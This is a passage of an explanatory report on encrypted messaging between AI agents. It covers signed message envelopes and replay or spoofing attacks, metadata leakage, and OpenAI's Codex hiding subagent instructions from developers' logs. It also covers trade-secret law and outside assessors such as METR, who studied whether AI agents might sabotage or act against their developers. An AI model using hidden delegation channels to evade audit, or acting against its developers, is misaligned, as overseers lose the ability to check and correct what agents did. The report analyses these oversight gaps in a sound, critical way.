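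Each message travels in a signed envelope, which Chapman calls a Governed Object, and the whole envelope is encrypted. The envelope for the hospital's offer would hold a unique number, the agent's name, the time, the type of content and the offer itself. It would also state a purpose, such as "coordination:proposal", and could set an expiry time. Chapman advises against decimal fractions because two programs may write the same number differently, and the signature check would then fail. An offer of 84 euros would be written as 8,400 cents.

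Before acting on the offer, the supplier's software must carry out six checks in this order:

1. The envelope has the right structure.
2. The signature matches the name in the envelope.
3. That name belongs to the group member who sent the message.
4. The envelope has not expired.
5. The receiver has not already accepted an envelope with this number from this agent.
6. The stated purpose is on the receiver's own list of permitted purposes.

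Chapman warns that programmers will be tempted to leave out the comparison of signer and sender because it looks redundant after the signature check. Without this comparison, the carrier's agent in the delivery group could take an envelope that the supplier's agent signed earlier and pass it to the group as though the supplier's agent had just sent it. The signature would still be valid. The rule against accepting an envelope twice deals with a related trick, in which somebody re-sends a genuine payment authorisation hoping to be paid again.

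An envelope may give a lifetime in seconds, an absolute expiry date, or both. Chapman's software used to ignore the lifetime whenever a date was present, so a sender could keep a short-lived envelope valid indefinitely by adding a date far in the future. The envelope would have passed every other check. Chapman found the mistake by writing tests from the text of the draft instead of from the code, and the draft now requires software to use the earlier of the two expiry times.

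None of this stops the operator of the supplier's server from using a decrypted message for any purpose or keeping it indefinitely. Chapman acknowledges this but argues that the signed purpose turns a breach nobody could detect into one that somebody can be blamed for. That seems a little generous, because the sender's signature proves only what conditions the hospital attached to its data. The hospital would still need separate evidence that the supplier had broken them.

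The expiry rule also causes a problem for auditors. A receiver that follows the draft may not keep the contents after expiry unless a separate legal duty requires it, and an internal audit policy does not count. This conflicts with one of the draft's main aims, which is to give businesses lasting evidence of what the other side's agent asserted, because nobody can verify the signature without the contents it covers. If the supplier's agent sent its offers with a lifetime of one hour and the hospital had no legal duty to keep them, the hospital would have to delete the best evidence of what the supplier had promised. The two sides could agree on longer lifetimes, but the sender sets them.

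The draft has an open-source implementation, Atom, which Chapman says is running on a small public network. The group features have passed a test with three agents on one machine. Nobody has yet shown that software another team wrote from the draft alone can exchange messages with Atom.

### What stays visible

Neither MLS nor Chapman's draft hides metadata, which can give away a lot when the agents have revealing names. Dangol gives the example of an agent that looks up a sanctions-screening service and then contacts agents for payment settlement and contract review. An observer might well conclude that someone is arranging a cross-border deal.

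Dangol tested possible remedies on simulated A2A workflows of eight kinds, so a random guess at the kind would be right 12.5% of the time. A classifier given only opaque addresses, sizes, times and directions identified the kind correctly 99% of the time. With only the first tenth of a workflow, it was right 70% of the time.

| Protection | Correct guesses from network metadata |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
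| A fresh address for every interaction | 95% |
| Messages padded and sent in batches | 99% |
| Both together | 42% |

Either measure is nearly useless alone because the classifier can still use the other clue. Using both makes a large difference, though 42% is still more than three times chance. The number and order of messages still reveal some information, which dummy traffic might also hide. The percentages depend on how Dangol built the simulation, but the pattern held when the number of workflow types and the amount of timing noise changed.

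An agent that asks a registry for "a seller of pulse oximeters" tells the registry what it wants to buy before it sends any messages, and padding later traffic can't hide that. Agents can avoid the lookup by exchanging addresses another way, for instance in the contract.

Existing anonymity systems could hide more, but each has drawbacks. Mixnets shuffle messages from many senders and add dummy ones. Dangol rates them as the strongest overall but slow. Tor is mature, but if an agent publishes a permanent Tor address, others can recognise the agent by that address. SimpleX, a messaging system without user accounts, gives each connection its own identifiers, but its relays still see the timing and volume of messages.

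These systems also conflict with the way businesses establish trust. A2A's usual authentication methods assume that an agent has a lasting identity. Chapman's draft goes further and ties everything an agent signs to one permanent key. SimpleX is designed for deniability, so that a conversation leaves no proof of who took part, but a hospital in a dispute over 450 surplus oximeters wants that proof. Dangol suggests credentials that show what an agent is entitled to do without revealing which agent it is. Those might let a supplier's agent prove that it holds a medical wholesaler's licence, but the hospital would still need a name for the contract.

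### SLIM, XMTP and the Agent Network Protocol

Several other projects already offer end-to-end encryption for agents. The most direct alternative to Chapman's draft is SLIM, from the open-source project AGNTCY. SLIM can carry A2A messages in place of ordinary web connections. It encrypts them with MLS in software that runs alongside each agent, and the servers in between only forward messages and have no keys. Once an agent registers with one of these servers, it can receive messages from behind a firewall, so the hospital doesn't have to open its own server to the internet.

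SLIM forwards messages by names made up of an organisation, namespace, service and instance. AGNTCY's example includes the words "production" and "search-agent". A server forwarding traffic for an agent called "oximeter-purchasing" at a named hospital could infer the agent's task from its name, with little need for Dangol's classifier. The names also persist, so the server can link one day's traffic to the next. A2A over SLIM so far works only between pairs of agents, with group support still to come. AGNTCY mentions real-world deployments with delays of less than a second but doesn't name any.

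XMTP's *Secure interoperable agents* describes a decentralised network with MLS encryption and group chats. Users are anonymous by default, which may suit a person seeking medical advice from an agent better than a company's purchasing department. Because XMTP uses MLS, the participants' own software holds the keys. XMTP's description for agent developers doesn't cover how that software stores the keys or what the network's servers can observe.

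The Agent Network Protocol is an open-source design in which each agent publishes its public keys at a web address, and two agents exchange messages to derive a shared key. As in the other systems, the agents are meant to hold the keys, and the web addresses remain visible. According to Dangol, published security comparisons that include the protocol have concentrated on identity, permissions and content leaks, and have paid little attention to who can see which agents are in contact.

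| System | Who holds the keys | What others can see | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A over TLS | Every machine where a hop ends | Intermediaries that end a hop can read everything | In production, with more than 150 organisations behind it |
| Chapman's draft | The machines that run the agents | Endpoints, size and timing | One implementation on a small public network |
| SLIM | The machines that run the agents, if MLS is on | Lasting, descriptive names, plus size and timing | Version 1.0 is out; AGNTCY names no users |
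| XMTP | The participants' software | At least size and timing, which MLS does not hide | Available to developers; its agent page names no users |
| Agent Network Protocol | The two agents | Web addresses, size and timing | Open-source code; scale of use unclear |

Instead of MLS, Microsoft's AgentMesh Wire 1.0 specification uses the key agreement and message encryption that the private messaging app Signal made popular. Hashgraph Online's *Building End-to-End Encrypted Agent Conversations with Registry Broker* describes a scheme with the same key agreement. In that scheme, a broker stores the agents' messages only as ciphertext, but it also keeps the register of their public keys. A dishonest broker could give each agent one of the broker's own keys in place of the other agent's, then decrypt every message and encrypt it again for delivery. Hashgraph Online tells developers to confirm identities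 before they start a session. In Chapman's draft, an agent's name is its key, so the hospital's agent would notice the swap as long as it had learned the supplier's name from somewhere other than the broker.

A developer can also leave the encryption off. In SLIM, encryption is a setting for each session. Hashgraph Online's scheme has three settings, one of which uses encryption where possible and otherwise falls back to plaintext. Chapman's draft also allows unencrypted envelopes, though not for confidential data when the two agents could have set up an encrypted session. Falling back to plaintext lets orders continue when something breaks, but it also means that a fault in the supplier's key server could let the broker read the hospital's offers again, and nobody would notice unless the software raised an alarm. The hospital can prevent this by choosing the setting that blocks messages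 that can't be encrypted.

### Where an agent's end is

All these designs protect a message only as far as the machine that runs the agent's encryption software, which is often a rented server. The Agentic AI Foundation says that Amazon's cloud can host and operate A2A agents and that Google's and Microsoft's clouds also support them.

Chapman's draft does little to keep the owner of such a server away from the keys. It requires operators to guard stored group keys as carefully as the agent's long-term private key, for example with file permissions, but it doesn't require them to encrypt the group keys on disk. File permissions keep out the server's other users but are little obstacle to its administrator. The draft also recommends hardware that never lets the private key out. That prevents theft of the key, but an administrator could still read the plaintext as the agent does, or have the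 hardware sign a message.

A hospital that buys a finished agent from a vendor may have no access to the keys. The vendor could still advertise end-to-end encryption, even though the encrypted channel would run between the vendor and the supplier.

The hospital can find out how its own agent runs, but it has much less control over the supplier's. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, an essay by Nabil Benamar of Moulay Ismail University, describes the same problem for people who use encrypted messaging apps. If the recipient's AI assistant has access to the app, it can read a message after decryption and send it to the company behind the assistant, and the sender has no way to know. Benamar proposes keeping this access off until the user agrees to it. That protects the user, but the other person in the conversation still gets no say.

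When businesses' agents message each other, they work by sending the text to a model provider, so there is no setting to turn this off. With MLS, the hospital's agent could be sure it was writing to the holder of the supplier's key, but it could not tell whether that key was on the supplier's premises, in a rented data centre or with a vendor that also ran agents for three competing hospitals. Sealed hardware can produce a signed statement of what code it is running, which would answer part of the question, but Chapman leaves such statements out of the draft. A hospital that wants to know will have to ask the supplier and put the answer in the contract.

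## Messages encrypted by the model provider: OpenAI's Codex

With MLS, the machines that run the agents hold the keys, and the servers between them carry ciphertext. OpenAI's coding agent Codex now does nearly the opposite for some of its messages. Codex edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, while the model that directs it runs on OpenAI's servers. For a large job, a main agent can split the work among subagents. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads" into Codex's public source code, which hid many of the main agent's instructions from developers.

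### One delegated task

Suppose that, after the mistaken order for 500 oximeters, the hospital wants its purchasing software to reject any order above 100 units. A developer gives the job to Codex, and the main agent delegates the new rule to a subagent. *Codex Is Still Open Source*, an essay about the change, describes the route that such a task takes:

1. On OpenAI's servers, the main agent's model writes the task: "Reject any order above 100 units."
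2. The Responses API, the interface through which programs use OpenAI's models, encrypts the task.
3. Codex, on the developer's machine, receives the ciphertext, saves it in the session history and starts the subagent.
4. Codex sends the same ciphertext back to the Responses API, because the subagent's model also runs at OpenAI.
5. OpenAI's server decrypts the task and passes it to the subagent's model.

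Before June there was no second step, so Codex received and saved the task in plaintext. Now both ends of the encrypted channel are at OpenAI. The developer's machine is in much the same position as the broker between the hospital and the supplier, except that the developer is also the customer.

Suppose the finished software rejects only orders above 1,000 units. The developer can find the faulty line and see that the subagent wrote it, but can't tell whether the main agent asked for 1,000 or the subagent added a zero. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that teams also adjust their standing instructions to Codex by watching how the main agent divides up a job. They can still adjust them, but can no longer see how this affects what the main agent delegates.

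### Which messages and which models

OpenAI encrypts the text of three kinds of message:

- `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and gives it its first task.
- `send_message` passes a message to an agent that already exists.
- `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work.

A further change on 14 July removed the text of tasks from Codex's list of running agents, according to Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026).

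The subagent's actions on the developer's machine stay readable, including its commands, their output, the files it changes and the result it returns, so the hospital can still review the new code before using it. Vaughan also worries that a security team can't check whether the main agent passed a password to a subagent. OpenAI's servers would already have processed that password in the main agent's prompt, so the delegation wouldn't reveal it to another company. It would matter more if the subagent then used the password for an unauthorized purpose, since the log might show the command without the reason for it.

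The second version of Codex's protocol for subagents encrypts messages, while the first still sends them in plaintext. Which version a developer gets depends largely on the model. Encryption first shipped on 8 June. On 14 July, a new release of Codex made the second version compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, stayed on the first.

Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent V2 Governance Playbook* (2026) cites a bug report of 4 July that GPT-5.5 used the second version even when developers had switched it off. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI had apparently switched GPT-5.5 back to readable messages. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* still lists GPT-5.5's messages as encrypted, but it relies on the earlier bug report, so The Decoder's account is probably more reliable.

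Some developers found the new path unreliable. The Decoder mentions several who saw a task fail because OpenAI's servers could not decrypt it, in some cases when both agents used the same model. The cause isn't clear, but an earlier fault shows one way such ciphertext can fail. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how LiteLLM, software that can spread requests over several accounts, sent encrypted model data back to OpenAI under a different organisation's key. OpenAI's server refused the data because it could not verify it.

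That fault involved a model's reasoning and occurred months before the Codex change. If OpenAI ties encrypted messages between agents to one organisation in the same way, the hospital's agent could not send one to the supplier's agent, even if both used OpenAI. OpenAI would first have to build a way for two customers to share them.

### What OpenAI already encrypted

Codex's logs had gaps before June. Models such as GPT-5.6 produce reasoning before they answer, and Codex receives it as ciphertext. According to OpenAI's API reference, one use for this is to let the model continue from its earlier reasoning when a customer has a zero data retention agreement or tells OpenAI not to store a conversation. The server sends the encrypted reasoning to the customer's machine, which returns it with the next request.

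Similarly, when a conversation approaches the maximum length a model can handle, OpenAI's server compresses the earlier part into an encrypted block, a step known as compaction. Codex stores the block and sends it back but can't read it. The developer may still have the original messages, but can't check which details the block preserves. If compaction removed the limit of 100 units, the log would show the developer's request and the faulty code, but nothing readable in between to explain why they differ.

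*Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting a task goes further than encrypting reasoning, because reasoning records how one model reached its answer, while a task sets another agent to work. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a model's hidden reasoning can also include a decision to delete a file. But in that case the developer at least knows which agent made the decision, which may not be true when the task is hidden.

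### Rivals or privacy

The Decoder reported two suggested motives for the change and noted that OpenAI had confirmed neither. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's guide to its API's multi-agent mode states that messages between agents are encrypted but does not explain why.

Many developers suspected that OpenAI wanted to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A good instruction to a subagent shows how a strong model divides up a problem and what information it passes on. A rival with thousands of these instructions could train its own model to delegate in the same way. OpenAI had reason to worry, since The Decoder mentions suspicions that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had distilled its GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

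Encryption would be only a partial defence. According to the guide, developers can give a model their own tools. The model's requests to use those tools arrive in plaintext, so a rival could write its own tool for delegating tasks and collect what the model puts into it. These examples might be poorer than those OpenAI's own system produces.

The other suggested motive is privacy. OpenAI may have extended to subagents the method it already used for reasoning, which lets a customer's session continue without OpenAI storing the plaintext. This explains why the message travels through the developer's machine, but not why the developer can't read it, because a server that stores nothing can also receive the task back in plaintext, as it did until June. Encrypting the message would give some protection if someone stole the session history, but the thief would still get the developer's request,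 the commands and the code changes.

*Codex Is Still Open Source* mentions other theories, including that OpenAI wanted to protect the messages from tampering. A modified client program could change "100 units" to "1,000 units" on the way to the subagent. But a digital signature would let OpenAI's server detect the change while leaving the text readable.

Luna may have been exempt in July only because OpenAI had not yet added it, since by November the API's multi-agent mode covered every GPT-5.6 model. The exemption had seemed to support the distillation theory, because OpenAI would have less to lose from rivals copying its smallest model. Distillation still seems the better explanation for keeping the text from customers, but this is an inference from what the encryption does, and OpenAI may have had both motives or another one.

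### The proposal in issue 28058

Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of a payment service called Zolvat, reported the missing text on 13 June. The report, *Regression* (2026), is number 28058 in Codex's public list of issues. Remizov doesn't ask OpenAI to stop encrypting. Vaughan describes the proposal as a choice of three settings:

| Setting | What the subagent's model gets | What the developer's log holds |
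|---|---|---|
| `encrypted` | The task, by way of ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| `encrypted_with_audit` | The task, by way of ciphertext | Ciphertext and a readable copy |
| `plaintext` | The task, sent in plaintext | The readable task |

The middle setting would let the hospital's developer look up whether the main agent had written 100 or 1,000, without changing how the subagent received its task. Remizov has also built a modified version of Codex that works this way. It shows the task in the developer's terminal and labels messages in the subagent's history with their sender.

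The modified version caps each readable copy at 8 KiB, or about 1,300 words of English, to limit the size of the logs. The rule about oximeters would fit easily, but a task with a long contract pasted into it might not. An auditor would then need a warning that the copy was incomplete.

Remizov's software has no key, so it can't decrypt the message to make a readable copy. The proposal instead adds a separate, unencrypted field for the text. If the main agent fills in that field, it writes the task twice, and nothing guarantees that the two versions match. An agent could put 100 in the readable field and 1,000 in the encrypted one, by mistake or deliberately, and only OpenAI could tell. OpenAI could avoid this by having its server copy the text just before encrypting it.

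The proposal would do little harm to privacy. OpenAI would not have to store anything extra, and the readable copy would be stored on the customer's own machine beside the code and commands, as it was before June. A customer more worried about theft than about faults could choose the first setting.

Letting every customer switch on readable copies of the messages would defeat the protection against distillation, because a rival can open an account like anybody else. OpenAI might offer readable copies only to business customers whose contracts forbid training on them. It would then rely on contracts and trade-secret law instead of encryption. OpenAI would be less comfortable with that, but the hospital could find its mistakes.

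### OpenAI's reply and its compliance logs

Vaughan, citing the trade publication InfoWorld, reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the proposed changes, saying the protocol was still under development. The issue was still open on 25 July. Vaughan thinks OpenAI may have wanted the protocol to settle before committing to a format for readable copies. That is plausible, since a release four days earlier had included work to stabilise it, but OpenAI had already made the unfinished protocol compulsory for its larger models.

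Large customers might have another way to get the text. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026), published four weeks before the change, describes two sources of records. The first is a log of events that Codex can export to a company's own security systems. It includes the user's prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, tool results, and network connections that Codex allowed or blocked. The second is OpenAI's Compliance Platform, where business and education customers can get logs of Codex's activity.

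The article doesn't list messages between agents among those events. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Compliance Platform keeps these messages in plaintext. If it does, the hospital could ask OpenAI for the missing instruction, but it would have to trust a record that OpenAI controls. If it doesn't, the platform would be no more help with the faulty purchasing rule than the log on the developer's machine.

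OpenAI made a good case for such records in the same article. It explained that ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but the security team has to work out why. OpenAI's team uses Codex's logs to learn what the user and the agent intended. A main agent's instruction to a subagent is some of the best evidence of those intentions.

Vaughan also treats the missing text as a legal risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and whether a coding agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for. Writing software for a medical device is more likely to count than coding a limit on oximeter orders. Codex still logs that a delegation took place, so the dispute would be over how much of the delegation's content the law requires it to record.

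### Subagents in the GPT-6 models

By late November, OpenAI offered its own multi-agent system to companies that build products on its API. OpenAI's guide to the system lists GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models, and calls the feature a beta. The guide covers the API and not Codex, so it doesn't show how Codex handles the GPT-6 models. But Codex gets its ciphertext from the same API, and none of the settings in the guide turns the encryption off.

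| Model | Codex, July 2026 | API's multi-agent mode, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Encrypted at first, then apparently readable again | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Not yet offered | Encrypted |

The API encrypts both the task that the main agent sends to a subagent and the message that the subagent sends back, as the guide's example shows. But the guide's sample programs also print the text that subagents generate as they work, so a company can probably read a subagent's answer there, even though it can't decrypt the copy addressed to the main agent.

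The company can also see each message's sender and recipient, the task's name, and a setting for how much of the earlier conversation the subagent received. If the hospital's developer had written "100 units" in the original request and the main agent had passed on the whole conversation, the subagent would have received the right number. That would be a useful clue, although the main agent might still have told the subagent to use a different number.

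Subagents can create further subagents, with no fixed limit on the number of layers. An error in the first instruction could pass through several encrypted messages before it produced any readable output. OpenAI has also made summaries of the models' reasoning unavailable in this mode, which removes another possible clue.

### Ways around the encryption

Vaughan suggests reading tasks when Codex asks the developer to approve them, or running a small script that logs each task before encryption. He warns that the script might capture only ciphertext. Neither method seems workable if OpenAI's servers encrypt the tasks, because the plaintext would never reach the developer's machine.

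Developers can instead ask the main agent to write out each task in its readable output before delegating it. This is easy, but it produces only the agent's own account of what it asked for, which is the weakest kind of evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

Vaughan's more dependable suggestion is to avoid the built-in subagents. The hospital's software could run one Codex session to plan the work, save the instruction it produces in a file, and give that file to a second session as its prompt. The instruction would be readable because the hospital's own software delivered it. However, the hospital would have to build and maintain that software, and might lose some of the delegation skill that OpenAI has built into its models.

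Changing supplier might also help. Vaughan says Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot raise similar questions about what an operator can reconstruct, but doesn't report that any of them encrypts messages between subagents. The hospital can test any of these products by giving it a job that needs several agents, then trying to work out from the local records alone what each agent told the others to do.

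## Trade secrets in agent messages

OpenAI's most likely reason for hiding what one Codex agent tells another is that the instructions would show rivals how its models divide up work. The supplier could give a similar reason for refusing to show the hospital's auditor what its own agent wrote about oximeters. Both companies would be relying on trade-secret law, which protects business information as long as it stays secret. Companies don't register trade secrets, so no office checks the claim in advance, and a company may not have to prove that a message is a trade secret until a dispute reaches court.

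### The price limits

The European Union and the United States use nearly the same test. Article 2 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) sets three conditions:

- The information is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

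The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

The hospital's limit of 90 euros probably qualifies as a trade secret, since paying 84 euros instead of 90 for 500 oximeters saves 3,000 euros. The 1939 Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts followed for decades, would have excluded the limit. It covered only information in continuous use and gave the amount of a secret bid as an example of something too short-lived. Neither current definition requires continuous use, but the limit loses its value after the sale unless the hospital plans to buy again on similar terms. The supplier's floor of 80 euros should stay valuable for longer, because every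 other customer who learned it would ask to pay 80.

The offer of 84 is harder to protect because the hospital tells it to the supplier. It can remain secret from other suppliers only if that supplier has a duty to keep it confidential, usually under a contract.

The reasonable steps that trade secret law requires don't have to be perfect. Telling the model provider the limit under a confidentiality agreement is much like telling an accountant. A broker that can read the offers but hasn't agreed to keep them confidential is a bigger problem. End-to-end encryption would stop the broker from reading the offers, and would also help the hospital prove in court that it had tried to keep them secret. A company whose agent had put its price list in a private message on Moltbook would have had a weaker case.

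If the hospital's agent reveals the 90 by accident, the hospital may still have a claim under American law. The claim depends on whether the supplier, before materially changing its position, knew or should have known that it had learned a trade secret by accident. But the supplier's agent might use the number within seconds, and the hospital would have to show that the supplier should have recognised the disclosure as a mistake rather than a bargaining move.

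### The model provider's methods

A model provider has its own secrets, such as the hidden instructions it gives its models and the ways its models delegate work. Both the EU and the US let people work out a trade secret by studying a product they lawfully have, unless a contract forbids it. A provider that shows customers its models' delegation messages therefore depends on contracts to stop them from copying its methods. Encrypting the messages leaves customers less to study and is evidence that the provider took reasonable measures to keep its methods secret.

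One message can hold two companies' information. "Reject any order above 100 units" is the hospital's rule, even if OpenAI's model chose the words. The provider has a better claim to a large collection of such instructions, because under the directive information can be secret as a body even when people know the individual parts. But an auditor looking for an extra zero needs only one instruction, not the thousands a rival would want. The trade-secret argument against showing the auditor that one message therefore seems weak, though the provider would need some way to stop a rival from repeatedly posing as an auditor to collect many messages.

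### What A2A agents keep to themselves

A2A is meant to let companies connect their agents without exposing how those agents work. Under its principle of opaque execution, agents cooperate using the skills they declare and the information they exchange, and don't have to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. The supplier's agent can reject an offer of 78 euros without revealing its minimum price, its stock database or the model it runs on.

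The principle concerns what one agent has to tell another. It doesn't give the supplier a legal right to withhold anything from an auditor, or stop the supplier from opening its own logs. It also does little to prevent leaks, since a language model can give the secret away in an ordinary message by writing "we can't go below 80".

An auditor with the complete A2A exchange could see the offers, the acceptance and any files the agents sent each other. That should settle whether the hospital's agent ordered 50 oximeters or 500. The exchange wouldn't show whether the supplier's agent treated 50 as 50 boxes by mistake or to sell more, because any evidence of that is in the supplier's prompts and logs.

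This division can make an audit easier to agree on. The supplier can hand over every message without disclosing its floor of 80, unless its agent has already leaked it. The prompt contains the floor, so an auditor who also asks for the prompt should have a reason why the messages aren't enough.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main American case on whether a company loses a trade secret by giving it to the government. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The law let the agency use one company's data when considering a rival's application, and publish some of it. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation.

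The Supreme Court agreed that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property where state law recognises them. It also held that an owner loses the right by disclosing the secret to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. What Monsanto could expect from the EPA depended on the law when it submitted each set of data:

- Before 22 October 1972, the law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
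- From then until 30 September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Using or publishing those data could be a taking, for which the government would owe compensation.
- From 1 October 1978, the law set out in advance how the EPA would use and publish data. A company that still applied had accepted the terms.

A company can therefore disclose a secret to an authority without losing trade secret protection, as long as the authority has to keep it confidential. Even for the middle period, the Court left Monsanto to seek money and did not stop the EPA from using the data. The case also concerned a government agency, whereas a private auditor may owe the supplier only what a contract or professional rules require. The supplier should therefore get a confidentiality agreement signed before it sends any messages.

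In Europe, the supplier couldn't use the Trade Secrets Directive to refuse a competition authority that had the legal power to demand its messages, because the directive doesn't affect laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities in the public interest. The directive doesn't create that power. In a cartel case, competition law gives it to the European Commission and also requires the Commission to protect business secrets. The directive has a separate exception for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing and protect the public interest, which could cover an employee who found the suppliers' agents agreeing on a minimum price. American law similarly protects someone who confidentially reports a suspected crime to an official or a lawyer.

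### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets they receive, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it.

The confidentiality duty took effect well before some of the duties that would give authorities records to read:

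| Rule | Who has the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality under Article 78 | Authorities and others who apply the Act | In force since August 2025 |
| Technical documentation for general-purpose AI models | Model providers | In force since August 2025; models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| Answering the Commission's requests for information and allowing it to test models, with fines for refusal | Providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2026 |
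| Automatic logs for high-risk systems | Providers and operators of those systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

None of this gives a regulator a general right to read the oximeter negotiation. The Commission's new powers concern the model and its documentation, and buying hospital supplies isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A competition authority that suspected a cartel would do better to use competition law.

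### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have recently let outside assessors read their trade secrets while limiting what the assessors may publish. The assessors study models and safety practices rather than customers' purchases, but the same arrangements would suit an audit of agents' messages.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

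A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations to work inside the company. OpenAI had supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within categories set in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information |
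| Who may delay or block | Anthropic has no veto over publication | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |

Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, gives Anthropic's examples of the categories it may redact: customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. A hospital's negotiations would fall under customer data, so Anthropic could keep them out of a published report. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But according to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides whether something falls within a category, so it could interpret narrow categories more broadly.

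Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound a little stronger than it is, because METR has an agreement rather than the legal powers of a bank examiner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR during an assessment that ran from August to October, although METR got more access than it had expected.

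### Three sets of redactions

METR's reviews differ widely in how much they found the redactions limited public understanding. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions Anthropic had made in a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property. METR thought one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It still judged that disclosing any of the five passages would have hurt Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

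METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The November assessment was much worse for readers because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic made the redactions to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even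 to describe without revealing the secret.

For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The assessment began in August and may have followed older terms, so it is not a fair test of the new ones. However, information about how to train models faster might well fall under a narrow category too.

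The contrast between the reports probably has more to do with their questions than with Anthropic's attitude. METR can often explain whether a model might sabotage its developer without helping a competitor, but a competitor would want the evidence on how Anthropic speeds up its research. How much the supplier would have to reveal also depends on the question. If the dispute is about whether the order was for 50 or 500, settling it would reveal almost nothing. But if an authority suspects the supplier of selling below cost to ruin a rival, the evidence it needs is the supplier's costs, which are the information the supplier wants to keep secret.

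### The case for refusing access

The best argument for refusing an overseer is that nobody can reverse a disclosure. A court can fine the person who leaked the supplier's minimum price and award damages, but it can't make other customers forget that the supplier will sell for 80. The supplier may also be unable to prove that the leak cost it anything.

Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish agents' messages, but a much weaker reason to stop a few people from reading them under a duty of confidence. Anthropic, for example, considered its research methods too sensitive for the public but still showed METR extensive evidence about them.

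Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence wasn't false, but only someone who had read the private version could have pointed out how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

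Some overseers may still be a poor choice. On 27 November, the chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. Its head for the UK and Ireland replied that the information was highly commercially sensitive, and conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). The reply did not discuss letting the committee read the information confidentially. British parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, but parliamentary privilege would make it difficult for a company to sue over a leak, so Anthropic would have had less protection than it had with METR. That might justify offering the committee a supervised reading instead of a copy, but it doesn't obviously justify refusing all access.

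### The case that a promise is enough

People who want access can argue that a company has no reason to refuse if whoever reads its messages has a duty to keep them confidential. Regulators have this duty by law, auditors can accept it by contract, and *Monsanto* shows that information can remain a trade secret after a company hands it over.

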